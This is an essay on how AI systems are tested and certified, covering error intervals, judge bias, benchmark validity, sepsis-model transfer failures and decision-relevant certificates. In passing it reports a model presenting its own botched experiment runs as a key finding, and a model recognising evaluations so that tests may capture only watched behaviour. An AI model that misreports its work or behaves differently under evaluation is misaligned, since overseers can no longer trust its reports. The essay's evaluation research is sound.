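Suppose a judge produced the office's 98% score by marking 12 answers wrong. If the judge accepts every right answer but catches only half of the wrong ones, it missed another 12 errors, and the true accuracy is 96%. If it catches every wrong answer but also rejects 2% of the right ones, all 12 rejected answers were right, and the assistant made no errors.

Testers have to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also marked. These estimates add uncertainty that more test questions cannot remove, and Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes it. The problem is severe for an accurate system. If staff marked 100 randomly chosen answers from the assistant, they could expect only two wrong ones, far too few to learn how often the judge catches errors. They would need to collect wrong answers deliberately.

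Even the correction can mislead when testers measure a judge's accuracy on one model's answers and reuse the figures for another model. Fiedler (2026) studied this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scoring judges by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. Testers who reused the figures there could confidently conclude that the better model was the worse one.

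Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people and then treat its scores as if people had given them. But Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". He advises researchers never to run statistical tests on raw judge scores, and to correct the scores using a sample of human marks.

### The best of many tests

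Suppose the office tries 20 versions of the assistant, each with a true error rate of 3%. It tests each version on a fresh set of 600 questions and publishes the best result. Each version has about a 9% chance of making 12 or fewer errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is more than 80%. The office could then advertise 98% accuracy for an assistant that is 97% accurate.

Selecting the best result also makes its confidence interval less reliable. Each test has up to a 2.5% chance of producing an interval that lies wholly below the true error rate. Across 20 tests, the chance that the best result has such an interval can reach 40%.

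To avoid this, the International Network tells evaluators to adjust a system on one set of questions and report its score on another set they haven't looked at. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test. It also wants evaluators to record the settings they discarded, and considers preregistration, which means agreeing on the plan before testing, best practice. Keeping fewer questions for the final test makes the result less precise. If the office kept 150 of its 600 questions and found 3 errors, the interval would be about 0.4% to 5.7%.

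Chance can also make an upgrade look better than it is. Suppose the old version made 12 errors on the 600 questions, and the new version fixes 8 of them but makes 4 new ones, leaving 8 errors. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 12 changed answers would still happen about 39% of the time. Miller recommends comparing versions question by question, as here, because this removes some of the noise. Even so, he calculates that under plausible assumptions a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points.

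### Certification with Lumos

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for certifying systems built on language models. It produces the independent random questions that the interval needs. Certification takes three steps:

1. **Specification.** A developer writes a program that defines the situations to test, how likely each one is, and what counts as a good answer. The program builds each situation from a graph, which is a network of items and the links between them.
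2. **Random sampling.** Lumos runs the program a set number of times. Each run picks items at random, turns them into a prompt, sends it to the system and records whether the answer was good.
3. **Bound.** Lumos counts the good answers and computes an interval for the chance of a good answer, often with the Clopper-Pearson method.

In one specification, the program randomly places or omits a barrier in front of a car. A simulator draws the scene, and a model that can read images is asked whether the car needs to stop. The program's choice determines the correct answer, so simple text matching is enough to mark the model's response.

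Another specification covers questions about whether a right turn is possible. The model Qwen2-VL answered correctly in 83.2% of clear-weather scenes (interval 78% to 88%) but in only 6.0% of hard-rain scenes (interval 3% to 10%). Chaudhary and colleagues give the sample size as 200 for each test, but a score of 83.2% is impossible on 200 yes-or-no questions. A score of 208 out of 250 would match both the percentage and the interval.

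Whichever size is right, the two intervals are far enough apart to be strong evidence that rain made the model worse at this question. Chaudhary and colleagues also call the wrong answers unsafe, which has less support because the road was always clear, so every mistake was to reject a turn the car could have made. On the braking question, the same model did better in rain (an interval of 79% to 90%) than in clear weather (49% to 61%).

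For the deadline assistant, the graph could hold forms, years and kinds of applicant, and the program would draw a new combination for every question. This would avoid the problem with 12 wordings of each form. The interval would still apply only to questions the program can generate, which may differ from those people ask. Lumos also requires that the judge stay the same throughout and carry nothing over between runs. It doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so they affect the bound.

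### Rare failures

Random sampling works badly for failures that occur once in a million answers, because ruling out a rate that high takes about three million answers without a failure, by the rule of three. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on the chance of harmful output.

The method examines one fixed prompt. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The possible answers form a branching tree, and the probability of each answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers would give the exact chance of a harmful answer, but the tree is far too large to search completely. A partial search can still show that the chance is at least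 the total probability of the harmful answers it finds, because any it missed can only add to that total.

The search can therefore use guesswork without weakening the guarantee. Nazeri and colleagues prioritise branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity on known harmful answers. In one experiment, they asked a small Llama model for bomb ingredients. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to around 4% or 5%, depending on the settings. With the same budget, the search proved floors as high as 6 in 10 million. For a question about robbing a bank, the highest floor was about 13 in 10 million.

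The method requires access to the model's internals and token probabilities, and a detector that recognises harm. In three of the experiments the detector was a short list of forbidden words, so the proof concerns the chance that those words appear. The method also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever comes next. Wrong deadlines don't fit this assumption well, since an assistant could state a wrong date and correct it in the next sentence.

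A floor on a model's failure rate can prove that the model sometimes fails, but not that failures are rare, because the search may have missed most of them. To certify safety, an issuer needs a ceiling. Lumos can call a tool named Beaver, which calculates both for each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues used it to test prompts designed to extract an email address. On average, the chance that a small model called Qwen-3 kept the address private was between 52% and 76%.

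When they took one answer per prompt at the default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%. They explain that Beaver covers all the answers the model could generate, while the sampled answers show only its behaviour at those settings. So the higher figure is the better guide for people who use the default settings, but it is little help in judging the risk if someone can change them.

### Three conclusions from 600 answers

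The office might draw any of these conclusions from its 12 errors, each stronger than the one before:

1. The assistant gets between 1.0% and 3.5% of questions like these wrong.
2. The assistant gets no more than 2% of questions like these wrong.
3. The assistant gets no more than 2% of questions wrong on any form.

The test supports only conclusion 1, at 95% confidence, and only if the office drew the questions independently at random, marked the answers correctly and didn't pick this result from several tests.

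Conclusion 2 wrongly treats the observed error rate as a maximum. If the true rate were 2.5%, about a quarter of such tests would still produce 12 or fewer errors. The office could have claimed a maximum of 2%, at 95% confidence, if it had found 6 or fewer errors.

Conclusion 3 would be the most useful to the woman with the appeal, but it has the least support. Suppose 20 of the 600 questions were about tax appeals and the assistant answered all 20 correctly. Its error rate on appeals could still be as high as 14%.

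## Correctness: whether the test matches the claim

The office's most cautious conclusion was that the assistant gets 1.0% to 3.5% of questions like these wrong. Testing 6,000 questions instead of 600 would narrow that range. The extra questions wouldn't help if the office had measured the wrong property, asked questions unlike those of real users, tested different software from that on its website, or tested a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

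### The property behind the name

Suppose the label beside the question box read "safe" instead of "98% accurate". The office might have based that word on a test in which the assistant refused 588 of 600 improper requests, such as how to forge a permit. An assistant that refused every question, including the woman's question about her appeal, would have scored 100% on that test.

Published safety tests have a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. Benchmarks for an ability such as reasoning mostly agreed. Benchmarks that shared a safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Models that were better at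 refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests that penalise needless refusals, so a model with a high "safety" score can be a less helpful assistant.

One widely used bias test, BBQ, tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. This score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, and a developer might be able to raise it just by improving the model's reasoning.

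How a test is marked also matters. Desai and colleagues took tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and separated those that a language model marks from the rest. Tests with the same kind of marking tended to rank models alike, and once they were separated this way, sharing a topic no longer made any difference.

These tests may all be sound despite their weak agreement, because "bias" covers several things and each test may measure a different one. An issuer who writes "passed a bias test" therefore has to say which kind of bias the test measured.

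Many benchmark designers don't give that much detail. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistics to compare results, the figure Arawjo cites. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which cites the review, reports that 21.7% didn't define what they claimed to measure. About half of the concepts had no agreed definition, with "harmlessness" a typical example, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so it is a better guide to academic practice than to current commercial testing.

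Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. It can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses a mathematics exam in which students can't use calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

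*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), by Jianru Shen (not the Max Shen who proposed behaviour certificates), used a test with a cruder fault. The test was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The right answer came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After Jianru Shen shuffled the options, the same program would have scored 24.8%.

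### From one hospital to another

Max Shen's example of an incorrect certificate comes from medicine. Developers of early deep-learning models trained and tested them on data from one hospital, then concluded that they would work at another. The evidence supported a claim only about the first hospital, because other hospitals may have different equipment, patients or record-keeping habits. A difference between the inputs a model is tested on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift.

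The best-documented case of a medical model performing worse outside its developer's tests is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The software company Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

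In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

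The researchers mainly blamed the definition of sepsis, not the new hospital. Epic's developers had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician stepped in, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a team member, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides were measuring different things. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later test that used only data from before patients had any tests or treatment. The model then did no better than chance, so it may have been picking up doctors' suspicions. That makes it little use as an early warning, even if it does well on billing records.

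The hospital also matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside checks on the first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

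Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had done so. The new version beat the old one at every site, and its results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests. But the score at which an alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases varied widely:

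| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Area under the curve | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients met the definition within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard their scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues want every hospital that adopts the model to check it locally.

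### A threshold that didn't transfer

Language models have the same difficulty. Jianru Shen asked small models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, so that a system could pass doubtful questions to a person. Shen used a set of school science questions to set the cut-off for "doubtful", aiming to keep errors to 20% of the questions the model answered itself.

Jianru Shen then reused the cut-offs of five models on TruthfulQA. All five exceeded the 20% limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it by 29.6 points, getting about half of its answers wrong. Two of the five models had done well enough on the science questions to qualify for a statistical guarantee, calculated with the same Clopper-Pearson method that gives the deadline assistant its range of 1.0% to 3.5%. They still exceeded the limit, by 1.3 and 10.8 points. The mathematics was correct,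 but the guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the old ones, and the paper describes it as void when they don't.

Inputs can also differ in form, because many tests ask one question and stop, while people carry on the conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse, in relative terms, when the same instructions arrived over several messages instead of one. NPR found a similar weakness when its reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates when the reporters said they were in a hurry. A test that stopped after the first question would have recorded five refusals.

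### The product that people use

Anthropic objected to the use of the developer interface in the voting study that NPR covered. The researchers responded by comparing answers from that interface with those on the public website. That is the right kind of reply, but the comparison was an internal study, so voters have to take the researchers' word for it.

The same argument came up in 2024. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* describes a test in which Meta's Llama 2 said that Californians could vote by text message. Meta answered that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not the product the public would use, and that most of the public product's responses to the same prompts had sent people to state election authorities. If that is right, the test was fair evidence about Llama 2 but poor evidence about what a voter would have read. Testers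 could avoid the dispute by typing every question into the public page, but they use developer interfaces because these let them send many questions automatically and repeat a test under the same conditions.

An average over several products can mislead too. The 13.9% error rate in the 2026 voting study is an average over seven chatbots, but the rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so a claim about "AI chatbots" in general is of little help to someone who uses only one.

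Products also change after a test. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved how Copilot responds to questions about elections. The figure of one in four therefore applies to an earlier version of Copilot, and Microsoft did not give a new figure in its statement. Microsoft announced this change, but a provider can also alter a model, its instructions or its filters without telling anyone, and the page will look the same to users.

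A chatbot that searches the web can give different answers over time even if its provider changes nothing. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that in October 2026 the disinformation watchdog NewsGuard asked several AI tools about an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated it. When AFP tried again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said little reliable information had been available at the time of the first test. Both tests may have been accurate when they were run, even though they gave opposite results within weeks.

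People can exploit this deliberately. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes how a BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes inventing and publishing a story that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. By the next day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating parts of it, though Claude was not. If the office gave its assistant a search tool, the old result of 12 errors in 600 would no longer apply, because the assistant might take a deadline from an out-of-date page or from another country's tax office.

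### Models that recognise a test

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions, a problem called contamination. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on newly written questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and they think contamination is the likely reason. The usual precaution is to test models on new questions that the developer has never seen.

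Tests are less useful if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's testing, found increased signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. These signs don't show that it behaved differently as a result, but a test might measure only how the model acts when it expects someone to check, while the user needs to know how it acts the rest of the time. A larger sample would measure behaviour during tests more precisely, but it would not show how the model acts outside them.

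How much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens a certificate depends on the contract. Recognising a test doesn't improve the deadline assistant's knowledge of tax law, though it might make the assistant more careful. The problem is greater for promises about conduct, such as that an agent never deletes a file without permission or never claims to have finished work that it skipped. A clean record on these promises is weaker evidence if the model could have recognised the test. A bad result is weakened less, because the model misbehaved even though it may have recognised the test.

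Testers can make tests harder for the AI to recognise by copying real requests closely or mixing test questions into ordinary traffic. They can also review a sample of real conversations afterwards, as the Government Digital Service did in its pilot. Reviewing real conversations gives the best evidence of everyday behaviour, but staff have to read what people typed about their own affairs, and some of those people will already have acted on a wrong answer.

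### What a proof covers

Formal verification seems to avoid these problems because it doesn't rely on a sample. Engineers write the desired property as a formula and use mathematics to show that it holds for every possible input. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, use the example of a robo-adviser, which is software that recommends investments. With *x* for a customer's answers and *f*(*x*) for the recommendation, part of the property is:

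for every *x*: RiskAverse(*x*) → LowRisk(*f*(*x*))

The property is that a customer who wants to avoid risk always gets a low-risk portfolio. A program called a solver looks for a customer for whom this fails. If it shows that no such customer can exist, the property holds for everybody, including people with combinations of answers no tester would have thought of. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, which the engineers can use to correct the system.

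Tausch and colleagues claim too much when they write that a robo-adviser with such a proof can safely go into use. The formula doesn't include fees or returns, and an adviser that told everyone to keep their money in cash would satisfy it. Somebody also has to define LowRisk. If the definition is a list of funds from last year, the proof will still be valid after one of those funds becomes risky.

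A proof about the deadline assistant would have the same limits. The office could add a small program that blocks any date missing from the official calendar, and engineers could prove that no user will ever see such a date. That proof would be useful, and it would hold whatever people typed and whether or not the model recognised a test. But the woman could still get the deadline for renewing a permit instead of the one for her appeal, because both dates are in the calendar. To rule that out, the engineers would need a formula for "this person is asking about a tax appeal" that covers every way of phrasing the question, and nobody knows how to write one. They would also have to recheck the proof whenever someone changed the blocking program.

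Verification is difficult and takes a lot of computing, even for properties that are easy to state. It suits a few narrow promises that must never be broken, and ordinary tests can cover the rest.

### Narrower claims

Max Shen's remedy for the hospital error is to draw cautious, precise conclusions that take account of where the data came from. For the deadline assistant, such a conclusion might read: "In March 2026 the assistant on our public page gave a wrong date for 12 of 600 questions that users had typed in February." This sentence names the property, the inputs and the product. It avoids the word "accurate", which might also suggest that the assistant explains the rules well.

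But a narrow claim leaves more work to the reader. If the woman reads that sentence in November, she has to judge whether a result from March still applies, and she knows less about that than the office does. Listing what the test left out would help, for instance, "We did not test follow-up questions or forms introduced since March."

The technical version of the certificate should identify the system exactly, including the version of the language model, the instructions and filters around it, its settings, its tools and the date of its source documents. An outside tester can then repeat the test, and the office can tell when the certificate no longer applies. Users benefit only if the page also shows which version they are talking to.

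The office could go further and freeze the assistant, so that the public uses the same version that was certified. The assistant would then miss improvements, including corrections like those Microsoft says it has made to Copilot's election answers. The office can't freeze the web, so it would also have to confine the assistant to the office's own documents, which would leave some questions unanswered.

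### Expiry, retesting and withdrawal

An expiry date stops people from relying on an old result indefinitely, but the date is always partly a guess. If the office's deadlines change every January, a certificate from March could reasonably run until 31 December, but an unannounced update in April would make it wrong for eight months. It is better for a certificate to lapse on a fixed date or when the model, tools or documents change, whichever comes first, just as the proposed autonomy certificates for agents can lapse when a developer changes an agent's tools. The office then depends on its supplier to report changes, and may often have no valid certificate.

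Retesting fills those gaps but takes staff time. If a clerk needs two minutes to check an answer, 600 answers take 20 hours, and a monthly test takes 240 hours a year. It would take less time to ask 50 fixed questions every night, have a program compare the dates with the calendar, and run the full test only when something changes. This would catch many updates quickly, but it would miss a fault that affected only forms the 50 questions don't cover.

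The office also has to decide what result would make it withdraw the certificate, and sampling error complicates the choice. Suppose it withdraws the certificate whenever a new test finds more than 12 errors in 600 questions. If the assistant still gets exactly 2% of questions wrong, it has about a 42% chance of failing each new test by chance. If the office withdraws the certificate only at 21 or more errors, false alarms fall to about 1%. But if the true error rate doubles to 4%, a single test has about a one-in-four chance of missing the increase. A second test would catch most of the increases the first one missed, but users would see the old figure until then.

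Withdrawing a claim works only if the people who rely on it find out. The office can change a label beside a question box in minutes, but it can't recall a leaflet or a screenshot. From June 2021, hospitals had access to the poor results for Epic's first sepsis model, and from 2022 they had access to a better version. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025, according to Epic figures reported by Wong, Currey and colleagues.

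## Relevance: matching the certificate to a decision

A certificate is relevant to the woman with the appeal only if some result it could have reported would change what she should do. Otherwise, it doesn't help her, even if every detail is correct.

This criterion usually agrees with Shen's, which is whether the test matches the reader's trust contract, but it is easier to apply. An issuer can list the results a test might produce and ask what the reader should do after each one. If the answer is always the same, the test can't help her decide, however closely it matches her contract. A result that confirms her plan is still relevant if a different result would have changed it.

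### Decisions that non-experts face

| Decision | A result that could change it |
|---|---|
| Which product to use | A gap between two products on the reader's own kind of task |
| Whether to use AI for this task | An error rate so high that the reader would do better without it |
| Whether to check an answer | The error rate, and how many errors a check catches |
| Whether to let a child use it | How it responds to children in particular, for which ImpactBench has separate teenage and adult results |
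| Whether to let an agent act unsupervised | How often it does something that nobody can undo |

People who see only an average success rate can miss how a system behaves in the case that matters to them. Shen blames the fatal crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 on too much automation, because the pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. They needed to know what the autopilot did when an altimeter was wrong, which they could not have learned from its success rate across all flights.

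The reader must also be able to act on the result. In another of Shen's examples, a developer trusts an AI system enough to let it work almost independently. A user who has seen different evidence doubts that the system is fair and would prefer more human involvement, but can only accept the product as it is or not use it. Similarly, if the deadline assistant filed appeals without showing the date first, the woman couldn't check the date before filing, even if a certificate gave her good reason to.

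### When to check a deadline

Whether the woman should check the date depends on what she could gain or lose. Suppose a correct answer saves her time worth 5 euros compared with ringing the office, and a wrong date she doesn't notice costs her 400 euros. Checking the date on the form's page takes time worth 2 euros and catches nine errors in ten. If she catches an error, she rings the office, so she loses only the 2 euros' worth of time she spent checking compared with ringing at the start.

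With *p* for the assistant's error rate, her average gain per question, compared with ringing, is:

- without a check: 5(1 − *p*) − 400*p* = 5 − 405*p*
- with a check: 5(1 − *p*) − 2 − 40*p* = 3 − 45*p*

The 40 in the second line is a tenth of 400 because the check misses one error in ten. Checking is better than not checking when 3 − 45*p* is greater than 5 − 405*p*, which means *p* is above 2/360, or about 0.56%. Using the assistant with a check stops being worthwhile when 3 − 45*p* falls to zero, at *p* = 3/45, or about 6.7%.

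| Error rate | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.56% | Use the answer without checking |
| 0.56% to 6.7% | Use the answer and check it |
| Above 6.7% | Ring the office instead |

The office's 12 errors in 600 gave an interval of 1.0% to 3.5%. That range is wide, but all of it lies in the middle zone, so she can decide to use the assistant with a check. Doing so gains her 2.55 euros per question if the error rate is 1.0% and about 1.40 euros if it is 3.5%. A test of 6,000 questions might give a more precise estimate of her gain, but it would almost certainly not change her decision.

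A result with fewer errors can leave the decision less certain. With no errors in 300 questions, the true error rate could be anything up to about 1%, and only some of the rates in that range would justify checking. To bring the upper bound below 0.56%, the office would need about 540 questions without an error. Even an assistant that gets only one question in 1,000 wrong has just a 58% chance of answering them all correctly. If one error did turn up, the office would need about 850 questions in all to reach the same bound.

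A statistician might object that the woman doesn't need to rule out every bad possibility, because her gains and losses are proportional to the error rate and her best choice therefore depends only on the average rate she expects. If she thought all error rates equally likely before the test, then after 300 correct answers she should expect a rate of 1 in 302, or 0.33%, and skip the check. If she began more pessimistic, as Shen recommends, she might still check. Two sensible people could make different choices after 300 correct answers, but neither would lose much, since a needless check costs 2 euros and skipping the check when the true rate is 1% costs 1.60 euros on average. After 540 correct answers, they have much less room to disagree.

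The zones also depend on the check. If the page she looks at has the same out-of-date deadline as the assistant's source documents, the check won't catch the error. If the check catches half of all errors instead of nine in ten, the middle zone shrinks to between 1.0% and 1.5%, and the office's interval no longer settles what she should do. The interval also doesn't settle it if she has no page to look at and the only check is a long phone call. A check that costs more than the 5 euros a right answer saves is never worth making, so she has to choose between trusting the assistant and ringing from the start. The dividing line between those two choices is 1.2%, which is inside the interval.

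### Stating in advance what each result would mean

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting the tests developers use to measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Among other things, the standard requires a report to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability. The report must also say what would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the developers recorded this before testing.

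The same requirement would suit the deadline assistant. Before asking its 600 questions, the office could publish what each result would mean for someone with 400 euros at stake, with 95% confidence for each boundary:

| Wrong answers out of 600 | Advice |
|---|---|
| 0 | No need to check |
| 1 to 7 | Unclear whether to check |
| 8 to 29 | Check |
| 30 to 50 | Unclear whether to check or to ring |
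| 51 or more | Ring |

This shows, before anyone runs the test, that it is relevant, because different results lead to different advice. It also makes a bad result harder for the office to explain away. The unclear rows show where more questions would be worth the effort.

The office can estimate what a test is worth. Suppose users think error rates of 0.2%, 2% and 10% are equally likely. With no certificate, their best choice is to check every answer, which gains them an average of 1.17 euros per question. If they knew the true rate, they would skip the check at 0.2%, check at 2% and ring at 10%, for an average gain of 2.10 euros. Knowing the rate is worth about 93 cents per question. If people with these stakes ask 10,000 questions a year, that comes to 9,300 euros a year, which easily pays for a clerk's 20 hours of marking. A real test would be worth somewhat less, because it leaves some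 doubt about the rate and some people won't follow the advice.

### Different stakes

People with other things at stake need other evidence. With the same savings and the same check, the boundaries move like this:

| User | Cost of an unnoticed error | No check needed below | Ring instead above | Best choice at 1.0% to 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver renewing a parking permit | 20 euros | 11.1% | 42.9% | Use without checking |
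| Woman with a tax appeal | 400 euros | 0.56% | 6.7% | Use and check |
| Business owner disputing a large bill | 20,000 euros | 0.011% | 0.15% | Ring |

The test of 600 questions settles the decision for all three, but it is larger than the driver needs. A test with one error in 50 questions gave an interval of 0.05% to 10.7%, which lies wholly in the driver's first zone. The office would need about 2,000 questions without an error to show that the business owner could sensibly use the assistant with a check, and about 27,000 to show that he could skip the check. Either test would cost more than telling him to ring.

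### A proof that the buyer doesn't need

Extra rigour can't rescue a certificate about the wrong thing. Take an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs, and a seller who can prove that small changes to a picture never change the app's answer. In symbols, for each picture *x* in a test set,

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within a distance *ε* of *x*

where the distance is the largest change to any one pixel. Researchers call this property robustness, and a proof of it is as correct as a certificate can be.

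The proof doesn't help a person decide whether a mushroom is safe to eat. An app that called every mushroom edible would also have the property, because its answer would never change. Nor would the proof cover the variation in her own photographs, since moving the phone slightly can change many pixels by far more than *ε*. She should act the same way even if the seller had tried and failed to prove the property. The share of poisonous mushrooms that the app calls edible could change her decision, but with her life at stake, hardly any test would be large enough to justify relying on the app.

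The same proof might be highly relevant to a company that screens uploaded pictures, because people may alter a banned picture's pixels to get it past the filter.

### Epoch AI's real-work test

For people choosing between products, the most convenient certificate is a single score that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this index, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. A buyer who saw only their scores might choose between them at random or by price.

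In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round that shows what that standard involves. A model's score is the share of items on a marking scheme that its work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The best two models scored 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The items a model misses can be the important ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

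None of the six newer models met the standard, so an employer deciding whether to let one do this work unsupervised should refuse them all, including the two that tied on the index. An employer who wants a draft for staff to correct may still find one useful, but needs to know which model would leave the fewest mistakes to fix. In the earlier round, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

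The two models that tied on the index scored differently on another test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, at about 5% of the cost per task. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a firm with thousands of small, easily checked jobs could reasonably pick Astra on price alone.

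A combined index can also hide differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who chose by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

Tests built from paid work are closer to most buyers' decisions, but they don't test whether AI can work out what the task is, which somebody in a real job has to do first. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of these tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect scores to rise as models become more useful. They conclude, however, that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

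### Choosing a comparator

An error rate of 2% may be good or bad, depending on what the reader would do without the assistant. The calculation for the woman with the appeal assumed that the office's staff never give a wrong date. If they get 1% of dates wrong and she never notices, their errors cost her an average of 4 euros per question when she rings. She also runs this risk when she catches an error by the assistant and then rings, so her average gain from using the assistant with a check becomes 7 − 48.6*p*. Using it with a check is then better than ringing up to an error rate of 14.4%, instead of 6.7%. The 0.56% boundary between using the assistant with and without a check hardly moves, because when she uses the assistant she rings only after catching an error, which is rare.

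Different readers need the assistant compared with different alternatives. Someone who would otherwise guess or miss the deadline needs a comparison with having no help. For many people the realistic alternative is a search engine, which McCaslin and colleagues mention as an example of a tool people already have. Someone who can visit an advice centre needs to know how often its advisers are wrong. An office could give all three figures, but if it can give only one, it should choose by asking its users what they did before the assistant existed.

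McCaslin and colleagues' standard requires developers who compare a model with people to report who those people were, how they were recruited, how well they did and how their test differed from the model's. Developers who make no human comparison have to explain why and offer another reference point. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers claim a model scores "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were. Developers have also compared new models with rivals' outdated scores. The standard covers only disclosure, so a developer could follow it fully and still choose a weak comparator, but readers would be able to tell.

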